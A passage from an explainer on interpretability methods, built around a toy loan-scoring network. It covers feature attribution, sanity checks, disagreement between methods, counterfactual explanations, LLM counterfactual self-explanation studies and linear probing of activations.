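IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ ∂f/∂x(i) dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′) and α running from 0 to 1

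On the line from (0, 0, 0) to (3, 2, 1), income exceeds debt at every point after the start, so the gradient there is 1 for income, −1 for debt and 0 for the postcode. Multiplying by the distances 3, 2 and 1 gives (3, −2, 0), which also adds up to 1.

Both methods satisfy completeness and null input, and neither contains a mistake, yet they disagree about how much income and debt contributed. This is because the Shapley calculation includes an application with a debt of 2 and no income, where the floor at zero hides the debt's effect, while the straight line never passes through such a case.

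**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single case. It creates altered copies of the application by switching some inputs off, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a linear model g to the results by minimising:

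Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Each z records which inputs are switched on in a copy, π(z) is that copy's weight, and Ω penalizes complexity. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

For the loan model, suppose that switching an input off means setting it to zero, that each input switched off multiplies a copy's weight by a quarter, and that there is no penalty. The coefficients are then 1.4 for income, −1.6 for debt and 0 for the postcode, so debt appears to matter more than income. If all copies have equal weight, the coefficients are 2, −1 and 0, the same as the Shapley values. LIME does not guarantee completeness with either weighting. With the unequal weights, the fitted model gives the applicant a score of 1.08 instead of 1.

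### How the baseline changes the answer

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of method. If the baseline is an approved applicant, (5, 2, 0), whose score is 3, Shapley values and integrated gradients now agree on (−2, 0, 0) for the refused applicant. Income, which had a positive attribution against the zero baseline, now accounts for the whole shortfall. Debt has an attribution of zero because both applicants owe the same amount. This comparison is probably more useful to someone who wants to know why they were refused, since few people would compare themselves with an applicant who had no income.

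The baseline also explains an apparent conflict between importance and attribution. Researchers often turn attributions into a global measure by averaging their absolute values over many cases. For the four past applicants and a zero baseline, debt has an average absolute Shapley value of 0.875 but a permutation importance of 0. If the lender had drawn its baselines from the same four people, every attribution to debt would also have been 0. The two measures differ here because the zero baseline compares the applicants with a debt-free person, and the population contains no such person.

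### A 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they classify local additive methods by the assumptions each one makes. "Additive" means that a method aims to break a prediction into contributions that sum to it. Their taxonomy has four main families, based on Shapley values, paths, gradients and perturbations. Five choices distinguish the methods:

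- the value function, which defines what it means for an input to be absent
- the reference, or baseline
- the path from the baseline to the case
- the perturbation distribution, which determines the altered copies and how close they are to the original
- the conservation rule, which fixes what quantity a method passes backwards from layer to layer

The last choice applies to methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the inputs, keeping the total constant.

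The table applies several methods to the refused applicant. Occlusion, the simplest perturbation method, sets one input at a time to its baseline value and records how much the score drops.

| Method | Calculation | Income, debt, postcode | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change to the application | 1, −1, 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the applicant's value | 3, −2, 0 | 1 |
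| Occlusion | Removal of one input from the full application | 1, −2, 0 | −1 |
| Shapley values | Average effect of adding an input, over all orders | 2, −1, 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient on a line from the baseline, times distance | 3, −2, 0 | 1 |
| LIME, weighted as above | Coefficients of a local linear model | 1.4, −1.6, 0 | −0.2 |

All six methods give the postcode zero, but a different value function can change that. Suppose half of all applicants are like the approved one, (5, 2, 0), and half are like the refused one, (3, 2, 1). The average score is 2, and the refused applicant falls short of it by 1. An interventional value function fills in the missing inputs at random from the population, regardless of the known inputs, and gives (−1, 0, 0). A conditional value function fills them in from people who share the known inputs. Knowing the postcode then reveals the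 income, so the result is (−0.5, 0, −0.5), which attributes half of the shortfall to the postcode even though the model ignores it.

The conditional result still satisfies a version of the null-input axiom, because knowing the postcode changes the expected score. But an auditor who took it as a description of the model would wrongly conclude that the model uses postcodes. Sarpong and Commey report that experts disagree about which version to use. Dominik Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, because the conditional version confuses association with causation. Kjersti Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional version tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. Janzing's argument is stronger for an auditor who wants to know what this particular model does.

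### Sanity checks on saliency maps

Saliency maps shade each pixel of an image by its attribution, which is often the size of the gradient. Researchers used to choose between methods by how convincing the maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether the maps depend on the model at all.

In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer backwards or in one layer at a time with the others left intact. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although it did no better than chance on new images. A useful map should change in both tests. The gradient explanation of the loan model passes a simple version of the first test. Swapping the two weights in the last line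 makes the score equal the postcode flag and changes the gradient from (1, −1, 0) to (0, 0, 1).

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions using gradients at a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter with no trained model.

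With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched the original ones. The outline probably survives because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which contains the bird whatever the weights are. Leblanc's example of two digit classifiers with similar saliency maps is a test of the second kind, so it counts against only some saliency methods.

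*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test results also depend on the images. It used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures, so this version gave no reason to prefer plain gradients. When a picture has a single object, the saliency maps for trained and random networks may highlight the same outlines because there is nothing else to highlight.

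The first test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of a new image model layer by layer, found that its maps changed considerably, and took this as a sign that the maps show what the model uses in the image. This conclusion is too strong because, as Sarpong and Commey note, passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. A map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what the model does with the image.

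### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues studied how often attribution methods conflict in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, nearly all of whom used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the results disagree. The interviewees judged disagreement by which inputs came top, in what order, and with what sign, rather than by the numbers themselves, which 24 of them considered impossible to compare directly across methods.

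By this standard, the Shapley values (2, −1, 0) and integrated gradients (3, −2, 0) for the loan applicant agree completely, because both rank income first with a positive sign and debt second with a negative sign. Occlusion and the weighted version of LIME rank debt first, so they disagree with both.

The researchers turned these criteria into six measures of agreement and compared six methods on four datasets of criminal-justice records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. The methods were LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. For a neural network trained on the criminal-justice data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On the news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top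 words in the same position.

Gradient × input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, and plain gradients with SmoothGrad, but methods from one pair disagreed with methods from the other. A possible reason is that the first pair multiplies a gradient by the size of the input or its distance from a baseline, while the second measures only how sensitive the output is to the input. In the loan model, an applicant's large income can dominate the first calculation without affecting the second.

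In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of responses described resolving conflicts between explanation methods by arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed making agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training the model. This may be convenient for people who have to present explanations, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model.

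Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking whether the methods answer the same question. They recommend confirming that both explain the same output and use the same inputs, then comparing their baselines and value functions, and then measuring the sampling error. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks should count as a conflict about the model. By this standard, much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured would count as methods answering different questions. The procedure doesn't help data scientists who don't know which question each method answers, and the survey responses suggest that many don't.

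### What attributions cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that even a correctly computed attribution can be useless for predicting what a model will do. Its main theorem applies to every complete and linear method, including Shapley values and integrated gradients.

Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, and an applicant has an income of 3. In model A, the score is one third of income. In model B, the score equals income up to 2 and then falls by one for each further unit. Both models give a score of 1 at income 3 and 0 at the baseline income of 0, so completeness requires income to have an attribution of 1 in both. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score, as in model A, or lower it, as in model B.

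Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this construction. They can build a model that combines almost any behaviour near a given case with any attribution. The model class only has to include certain piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do, and the baseline has to include values away from the case.

They state the consequence as a limit on hypothesis tests. Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with income. Specificity is the guaranteed probability of accepting "rises" when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of rejecting it when "falls" is true. The theorem is:

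specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, so the attribution is not guaranteed to beat guessing. This result covers the worst case over all the models allowed, and attributions might do better on real networks. To check, the researchers trained 10 networks on each of several standard datasets. They computed attributions for 20 test cases per network, then varied one input at a time to measure how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at identifying which inputs the model was sensitive to. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did well on images.

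Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, and the theorem limits what people can infer from them. Other authors have misreported it. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For example, the lender can enter a higher income to learn whether more income would help.

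Correlated inputs cause a separate problem, which Caraker and colleagues made precise in 2026. They proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can have all of three properties:

- faithful: it matches the importance of the inputs in each trained model
- stable: it stays the same when someone retrains the model
- complete: it places one input above the other in every pair (a third meaning of the word)

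Their proof takes four lines. Suppose the lender records two nearly identical features, salary and bank deposits. One training run produces a model that relies on salary, and another produces one that relies on deposits. A complete ranking has to rank one above the other, say salary above deposits. If the ranking is stable, it puts salary above deposits for both models, which is unfaithful to the second. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

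The size of the problem depends on the type of model. For gradient boosting, which builds each decision tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, their formula predicts that when two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, one will get about five times the importance of the other. In their experiments, the trees used the favoured input only about 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other. For random forests, which build their trees independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

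Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the importance scores, and reporting ties. The average describes what models of this type tend to learn, which suits a researcher studying credit risk. But a refused applicant is entitled to the factors the lender's model used, and the other models played no part in the decision. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single inputs cannot capture even some very simple functions when the inputs are correlated, so it scores groups of inputs instead. The lender would then report one score for salary and deposits together.

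### Importance for studying data or choosing inputs

Some researchers compute feature importance to find patterns in the data rather than to explain the model. A medical team might train a model to predict a disease, rank its inputs, and conclude that a certain protein deserves further study. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions do not support claims about the underlying phenomenon without strong further assumptions. In the loan model, the postcode has no importance, but postcodes could still predict who repays if incomes differ between districts. A feature can also be important to a model only because the model has learned a coincidence.

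The same SHAP calculation can appear in a paper about a model and in a paper about a disease. A reviewer who includes every paper that mentions SHAP will collect both. A rule that requires a claim about the model's behaviour would exclude the disease paper, unless the researchers also examined how the model reached its predictions.

Other papers use importance only to select inputs. If a team ranks 200 inputs and keeps the best 20 to shorten training, it learns nothing about how the model works. Importance can also mislead selection. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Daniel Fryer and colleagues in which the Shapley axioms do not lead to a good choice of inputs. This could happen if the lender records income twice and the model uses both columns equally. Each column then gets half the credit, and a cut-off might remove both.

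Feature selection contributes to explainability when its purpose is a model that people can follow. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents questionnaires that measure how well people think they understand an input, tested with 1,440 participants. Developers could use the scores to favour inputs such as "income" over vague ones such as "character". The paper's subtitle mentions "tabular feature importance", but the scores don't measure how much a model relies on an input, and developers can collect them before any model exists. A search for "feature importance" would retrieve this paper alongside work on permutation importance, although they have almost nothing in common except that both concern inputs.

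### Attribution to components and training data

Attribution can also apply to things other than inputs. Component attribution measures how much each part of a model, such as a hidden unit or layer, contributes to an output. In the loan model, setting h1 to zero lowers the refused applicant's score from 1 to 0, while setting h2 to zero changes nothing, so h1 gets an attribution of 1 and h2 gets 0. Data attribution measures the influence of training examples. If the lender removes one past defaulter from the training data and retrains the model, and the applicant's score rises from 1 to 1.2, the defaulter's attribution is −0.2.

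*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that these are three versions of one problem. In each case, a function assigns scores to a set of things for a given output. The paper also shows that separate research communities have developed much the same techniques for all three, as in these examples from its comparison.

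| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or altering one item | Occlusion | Retraining without one example | Disturbing or replacing activations |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | Integrated gradients | Influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining | Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing an activation |
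| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels, fitted to many retrained models | COAR, which estimates component effects with a linear model |

Removing one item at a time misses interactions, whether the items are input features or training examples. If the training data contain two copies of the same defaulter's record, for example, removing only one may change very little. Shapley values can account for such combinations, but Data Shapley requires retraining the model on many subsets of the training data, which takes far more computation than rerunning a trained model on altered inputs.

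Input, data and component attribution answer different questions, even when they use the same technique. Input attribution takes the trained model as given and identifies what in the application produced the score. Data attribution traces how the training data shaped the model, which may matter more to a developer looking for mislabelled records than to the applicant. Component attribution identifies where in the model the computation takes place. It often requires intervening on the activations, so it overlaps with representation engineering.

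Surveys define the scope of attribution differently. Sarpong and Commey limit their main subject to input attribution and treat Neuron Shapley as a borderline case. Barez and colleagues include training-data attribution in their survey of mechanistic interpretability but treat input attribution as a separate family of methods. A reviewer who defines attribution by technique would include attribution to inputs, model components and training data, while one who defines it as explaining an output by its inputs would include only input attribution.

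### Which inputs matter, but not how

A common objection to attribution, which Rudin's estate agent illustrates, is that it identifies the inputs that matter without explaining how the model uses them. A second lending model shows how much an attribution can leave out:

s = (2/3)·x1 − (1/2)·x2

This model gives the refused applicant the same score as the original, 1, and the same Shapley values relative to a zero baseline, (2, −1, 0), so someone who saw only these attributions could not tell the models apart. But if the applicant's income rose to 4, the original model would give a score of 2 and approve the loan, while the second would give about 1.67 and refuse it.

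Defenders of attribution can reply that some methods also assign credit to combinations of inputs, such as the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which Sarpong and Commey describe. For the original model, this index gives 3 to income alone, 0 to debt alone and −2 to the two together, which again adds up to 1. The interaction is −2 because debt lowers the score only when there is income to subtract it from. In the second model, the interaction is 0 because the effects of income and debt are independent. The index therefore distinguishes two models that have the same ordinary Shapley values.

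This reply works well for a handful of inputs but becomes less practical as their number grows. A model with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, and some interactions involve three or more inputs. A list of interactions for one applicant also doesn't include the general rule that the score can never fall below zero. Component attribution adds some of the missing detail by showing that the whole score passes through h1, but someone still has to work out what h1 computes.

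Another reply is that people often need to know only which inputs matter. A hospital may want to check whether a model that reads X-rays relies on a watermark instead of the patient's lungs, without needing to know how it would use the watermark. The objection has little force here, but the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies, because an attribution of zero does not prove that the model ignores an input. The hospital would get better evidence by removing the watermark from a set of X-rays and checking whether the predictions change.

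## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output. For the refused applicant, (3, 2, 1), one such explanation is "If your income had been 4 instead of 3, the lender would have approved the loan." Anyone who can run the model can check that an income of 4 gives a score of 2, which meets the threshold.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these explanations to help people affected by automated decisions understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without having to follow the model's internal logic. For example, if the applicant earns 4 but the lender has recorded 3, the explanation above gives the applicant grounds for a complaint. The lender can also provide it without revealing its formulas.

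### Searching for the smallest change

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the trained model's weights fixed and adjust the input. They look for an altered input x′ that solves:

min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original application, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is its score, and y′ is the desired score. The squared term penalises missing the desired score, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The weight λ sets how much the squared term counts relative to d. In practice, the method solves for x′, increases λ, and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

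In the loan model, the target is 2. Suppose only income may change, and call the increase t. For increases up to 1, the expression becomes λ(1 − t)² + t, and for λ above one half it is smallest at t = 1 − 1/(2λ). With λ = 1, the suggested increase is 0.5, which leaves the score at 1.5 and the loan refused. With λ = 10 the increase is 0.95, and with λ = 100 it is 0.995. The suggested increase approaches 1 but never reaches it, so an applicant could follow the advice exactly and still be refused. To prevent this, a lender using this method should aim slightly above the threshold.

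The search can also get stuck. The score of the person with income 1 and debt 4 stays at zero after any small change, so the gradient gives the search no direction to follow. Wachter and colleagues restart the search from several random inputs and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

### Equal costs, different advice

Cutting the applicant's debt from 2 to 1 would also lead to approval. If the distance is the sum of the absolute changes, this costs exactly as much as raising income by 1, so there is no single smallest change. Other distances give other answers:

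| Distance | Nearest approved application | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | Income 4 and debt 2, income 3 and debt 1, or anything in between | 1 |
| Sum of squared changes | Income 3.5 and debt 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Absolute changes, each divided by the input's typical spread (2 for income, 0.5 for debt) | Income 4 and debt 2 | 0.5 |

Wachter and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of its values from their own median. The same change then counts as smaller if the feature varies widely among applicants. If debts had a spread of 2 and incomes a spread of 0.5, the counterfactual for the same applicant would be a lower debt instead of a higher income, even though the model and the application had not changed.

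The choice of distance measure had a large effect in an experiment on law students. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades (GPA) and scores on the LSAT admission test. They then looked for the smallest changes that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. One student had a GPA of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. With squared changes, the nearest counterfactual had a GPA of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, and an LSAT score of 20.6. With spread-adjusted absolute changes, the GPA stayed at 2.7 and the LSAT score rose to 34.9.

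For the two Black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white. Wachter and colleagues take this as evidence that the predictions for those students depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. The same network produced counterfactuals for white students that did not mention race.

### Plausible, actionable, sparse and diverse

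A counterfactual can be close to the original case and still be useless, such as one that requires a GPA of 8.4, so researchers have added other requirements. A plausible counterfactual describes a case that could occur. An actionable one changes only what the person can change, so it wouldn't suggest a lower age. A sparse one changes few inputs, and a diverse set offers several ways to reach the desired outcome, such as more income or less debt. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, describe a widely used tool called DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which generates a set of counterfactuals at once and rewards closeness, sparsity and diversity together.

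*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) formalizes some of these requirements. For plausibility, a second function classifies each candidate, and the search accepts only those it labels plausible. The paper also discusses robustness, which requires the same change to work for every model in a set of likely replacements. If the lender might raise its threshold to 2.5 next year, robust advice would be to reach an income of 4.5. That is safer for the applicant but further from the original application, so a robust counterfactual usually isn't the closest one.

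People may not want the smallest change. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) describes two user studies that Delaney and colleagues ran in 2023, in which people made larger and more meaningful edits to misclassified images than algorithms did. This casts doubt on closeness as a measure of quality, at least for images, where the smallest change that alters a classification may be invisible.

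### One word for several things

**Causal counterfactuals** differ from counterfactual explanations in that they concern the world rather than a model. In the framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different, given what did happen. Evaluating it requires a causal model of how the facts affect one another. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, call the use of the word for both "somewhat confusing" and note that some researchers would not call the explanations counterfactuals.

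Suppose each extra unit of income leads our applicant to pay off half a unit of debt. Pearl's method is to infer from the known facts what is particular to this person, change the income, and then work out the consequences. With an income of 4, the applicant would have had a debt of 1.5 and a score of 2.5. The counterfactual explanation keeps debt at 2, which gives a score of 2. A causal counterfactual also doesn't have to change the decision, as in "With an income of 3.2, you would still have been refused."

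Wachter and colleagues leave out a causal model because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public, and because someone checking their file for mistakes doesn't need one. A clerk who mistypes a person's income, for example, doesn't change that person's debt. The omission matters more in science. Carloni and colleagues describe Zednik and Boelsen's contrast between a bank's model and a medical one. The bank's model makes the decision, so if it would approve a richer applicant, more income really would bring approval. But losing weight might not reduce a patient's actual risk, even if a diabetes model predicts a lower risk for a lighter patient.

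**Algorithmic recourse** recommends actions that would lead to a better decision. According to Carloni and colleagues, Karimi and colleagues argue that ordinary counterfactual explanations show people what they need to achieve but not how to achieve it. If extra income also reduces the applicant's debt, a rise of two thirds is enough, because it brings income to about 3.67 and debt to about 1.67. Artelt and colleagues use the term more loosely, counting any counterfactual for an unfavourable decision as recourse.

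**Adversarial examples** come from almost the same calculation as counterfactual explanations. An attacker looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a model classify it differently. Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name". But a counterfactual explanation changes something that should affect the decision, such as an applicant's income, while an adversarial change, such as adding a few faint specks to a picture of a cat, should make no difference. Attack methods also tend to change many pixels slightly, and the resulting images often fall just outside the range of real ones.

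**Activation swapping** changes an activation inside a model instead of the model's input. Researchers run the model on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. If h1 from the approved applicant (5, 2, 0) replaces h1 in the refused applicant's run, the score rises from 1 to 3 although the application stays the same. Researchers often call the second input the counterfactual, but they use it to study how the model works, not to advise an applicant.

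All this makes "counterfactual" a poor search term by itself. It also retrieves work on counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision to stay the same when a person's race or sex is changed, whereas a counterfactual explanation identifies a change that alters the decision. Adding "explanation" removes many irrelevant papers but misses those that only mention "recourse" or "minimum change required", a term from complexity theory that Artelt and colleagues trace to the same problem. Some papers also belong to two groups, since Carloni and colleagues found several methods that use causal models to generate counterfactual explanations. A reviewer will therefore need an inclusion rule based on what is changed (the input, an activation or a fact about the world) and whether the change produces a different model output.

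### Counterfactuals and attribution

Attribution with a zero baseline gave income 2 points and debt −1, but couldn't show what a higher income would do. A counterfactual shows this directly, and also distinguishes the two lending models that had identical Shapley values for this applicant. In the original model, raising income by 1 or reducing debt by 1 leads to approval. In the second, s = (2/3)·x1 − (1/2)·x2, the applicant would have to raise income by 1.5 or clear the whole debt of 2.

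However, a single counterfactual can leave out inputs that matter. "With an income of 4, you would have been approved" mentions neither debt nor postcode, so the applicant can't tell that the model uses debt and ignores postcode. All the attribution methods in the earlier comparison gave debt a nonzero value and postcode exactly zero.

Conti and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called Counterfactual Importance Distribution (CID). For a given case, they use DiCE to generate 50 altered inputs that change the model's decision and 50 that fail to. For each input feature, they estimate how its values are distributed in both groups, and call the two curves p and q. The importance of the feature is:

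importance = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 4 to 6 in the successful applications and from 3 to 5 in the failed ones. The distributions overlap only between 4 and 5, a third of the combined range, so income has an importance of 2/3.

Conti and colleagues tested CID on two medical datasets. On the diabetes data, SHAP and LIME shared 84% of their four most important features on average, while CID shared 57% with SHAP and 53% with LIME. The researchers then tested how faithful each ranking was by replacing the top-ranked features with average values, one after another, and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. On the diabetes data, CID scored 0.54 and the other methods scored at most 0.13. On the heart-disease data, LIME did as well as CID.

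The heart-disease scores are around 1.8 for both, but the paper defines the measure as an average difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The paper may have reported sums instead of averages. That would not change the ranking of the methods, but two datasets are still a small test. CID also depends on how DiCE generates its candidates, and its scores varied more between repeated runs than DiCE's own importance scores did.

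CID is hard to classify because it uses counterfactuals but produces feature attributions. Conti and colleagues say it could also rank the dimensions of a network's activations, which would make it a form of component attribution.

### How hard it is to find the nearest counterfactual

For the loan model, anyone can find the nearest counterfactual by hand. Artelt and colleagues collected results on how much harder this becomes for larger models, mostly with yes-or-no inputs. The usual question is whether any change up to a given size would alter the output. An efficient algorithm can answer it for a single decision tree or linear classifier. The problem is NP-complete for neural networks of the loan model's type (ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero), so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Combining models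 can also make an easy problem hard, since the question is NP-complete for ensembles of linear classifiers.

Artelt and colleagues proved that even finding a nearly optimal counterfactual is hard in the worst case. Their theorems use Wachter and colleagues' combined objective, with a fixed weight on the penalty for changing the input, and cover ReLU networks with one hidden layer, averaged decision trees and nearest-neighbour models. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an objective value within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best possible, for any polynomial p, where n is the size of the model.

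The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. One can build a model that gives the desired score only for inputs that satisfy the formula. If such an input exists, the best value of the objective can be tiny; otherwise it stays large. An algorithm with even a very weak guarantee could tell the two cases apart and so solve 3-SAT.

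These theorems concern the worst case and binary inputs, so they do not cover continuous amounts such as income and debt. Artelt and colleagues accept that fast approximate methods often produce useful explanations, and they recommend looking for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one. This is sensible for an applicant who just wants a way to get approved. But a lender that promises to report the smallest possible change may have to choose a model for which it can find that change, such as a decision tree.

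### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can produce counterfactuals for its own predictions. After the model makes a prediction, a user asks it to edit the input so that the prediction would change. Researchers test this by giving the edited input to the same model in a new conversation. The counterfactual is valid if the prediction changes as intended.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven open models on six datasets and found that how often the models produced valid counterfactuals varied widely between tasks. One model correctly answered 16 to a word problem about the weight of a box of sweets. When asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it wrote a version whose correct answer is 22, and then answered 26. On mathematical problems like this, most models produced valid counterfactuals less than 10% of the time. The rate rose considerably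 when the earlier conversation remained in the models' context, which suggests that they were partly repeating the requested answer.

Validity alone is a weak standard. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) also measured whether the changes were as small as possible. The researchers built three datasets containing every combination of a few features, such as age and education, and recorded each model's prediction for every combination, so they could identify the true nearest counterfactual. OpenAI's o3 always produced valid counterfactuals, but often by making extreme changes. When it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time.

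When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest possible change, the seven models' average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%, because most edits were too small. Across all datasets, the models found the exact nearest counterfactual in only 15% of cases, up from 3% without the instruction. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the stronger models' failures, since o3 always picked the closest of four options in a separate test. Another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, made no explicit attempt to predict its own behaviour in a sample of 30 reasoning traces. Instructing it to do so raised validity on the house data only from 21% to 23%.

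Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, got a more favourable result from ten open models, which they tested on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The share of edits that changed the prediction rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. The larger models' edits also overlapped more often with passages that people had marked as relevant.

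The two results are compatible. A model that replaces "dull" with "wonderful" in a review will probably change its own verdict on the film, but it could do this using general knowledge of reviews, without any self-knowledge. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, not whether a smaller edit would have been enough. Mayne and colleagues' test is harder to pass with general knowledge, so it is better evidence about self-knowledge. All the models in these studies are older than the best ones available in late 2026, which may do better.

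Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the important words before editing them. This usually produced smaller edits that matched human judgements more closely. But compared with the simplest prompt, it raised the success rate in 11 of 20 settings and lowered it in the other 9. Naming the words first therefore made the explanations more plausible but not reliably more faithful.

### Whether the boundary is the reason

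A common criticism is that a counterfactual describes where a model's decision changes, but not why the model decides as it does. Wachter and colleagues partly concede this, saying that counterfactuals describe a dependence on "external facts" and do not convey a model's internal logic. The rule "approve if income minus debt is at least 2" has the same counterfactuals as the loan network, so an auditor cannot tell from the counterfactuals whether the network encodes postcodes.

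The defence of counterfactual explanations draws on the philosophy of knowledge. If someone would stop believing a claim once a certain fact changed, that fact helps to explain the belief. Similarly, the applicant's income helps to explain the refusal because a higher income would have reversed it. This is a reasonable account of what a reason is, but the resulting explanation is partial. An applicant told only "you needed an income of 4" might pass this on to a friend with an income of 4 and a debt of 3, whom the lender would refuse. The explanation may also fall short of Regulation B if debt was one of the principal reasons for the refusal.

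Semifactual explanations, which Artelt and colleagues discuss, fill some of this gap by identifying changes that would leave the decision the same. One version gives the smallest set of input features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the values of the others. For the refused applicant, that set is an income of 3 and a debt of 2. Neither is enough alone, since a debt-free applicant with an income of 3 would get the loan, but together they lead to refusal with either postcode. This explanation names both factors and shows that the postcode made no difference. For ReLU networks, however, finding such a set belongs to a complexity class that theorists believe is even harder than NP.

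## Probing: what can be read from a model's activations

Researchers have to examine the loan model's activations to see that its hidden layer holds a copy of the applicant's postcode flag, because no counterfactual explanation of the refusal can reveal this. They can use a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the activations of one layer to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun. Probing became popular between 2016 and 2019, mainly as a way to find out what language models had learned about grammar. Companies now also use probes to monitor models.

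### Reading the postcode from the hidden layer

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a property and label a set of inputs with it.
2. Run the trained model on these inputs, leaving its weights alone, and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations for some of the inputs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the rest, and compare this with a baseline such as always guessing the most common label.

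The simplest probe is linear:

ŷ = g(W·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, training sets the numbers W and b, and g turns the result into a prediction.

To probe the loan model for the postcode flag, we record h1 and h2 for each applicant and use x3 as the label. Suppose training gives W = (0, 1) and b = −0.5, and g predicts a flag of 1 when h2 − 0.5 is positive. This probe predicts the flag correctly for every applicant, so the flag can be decoded from the activations even though h2 has no weight in the score.

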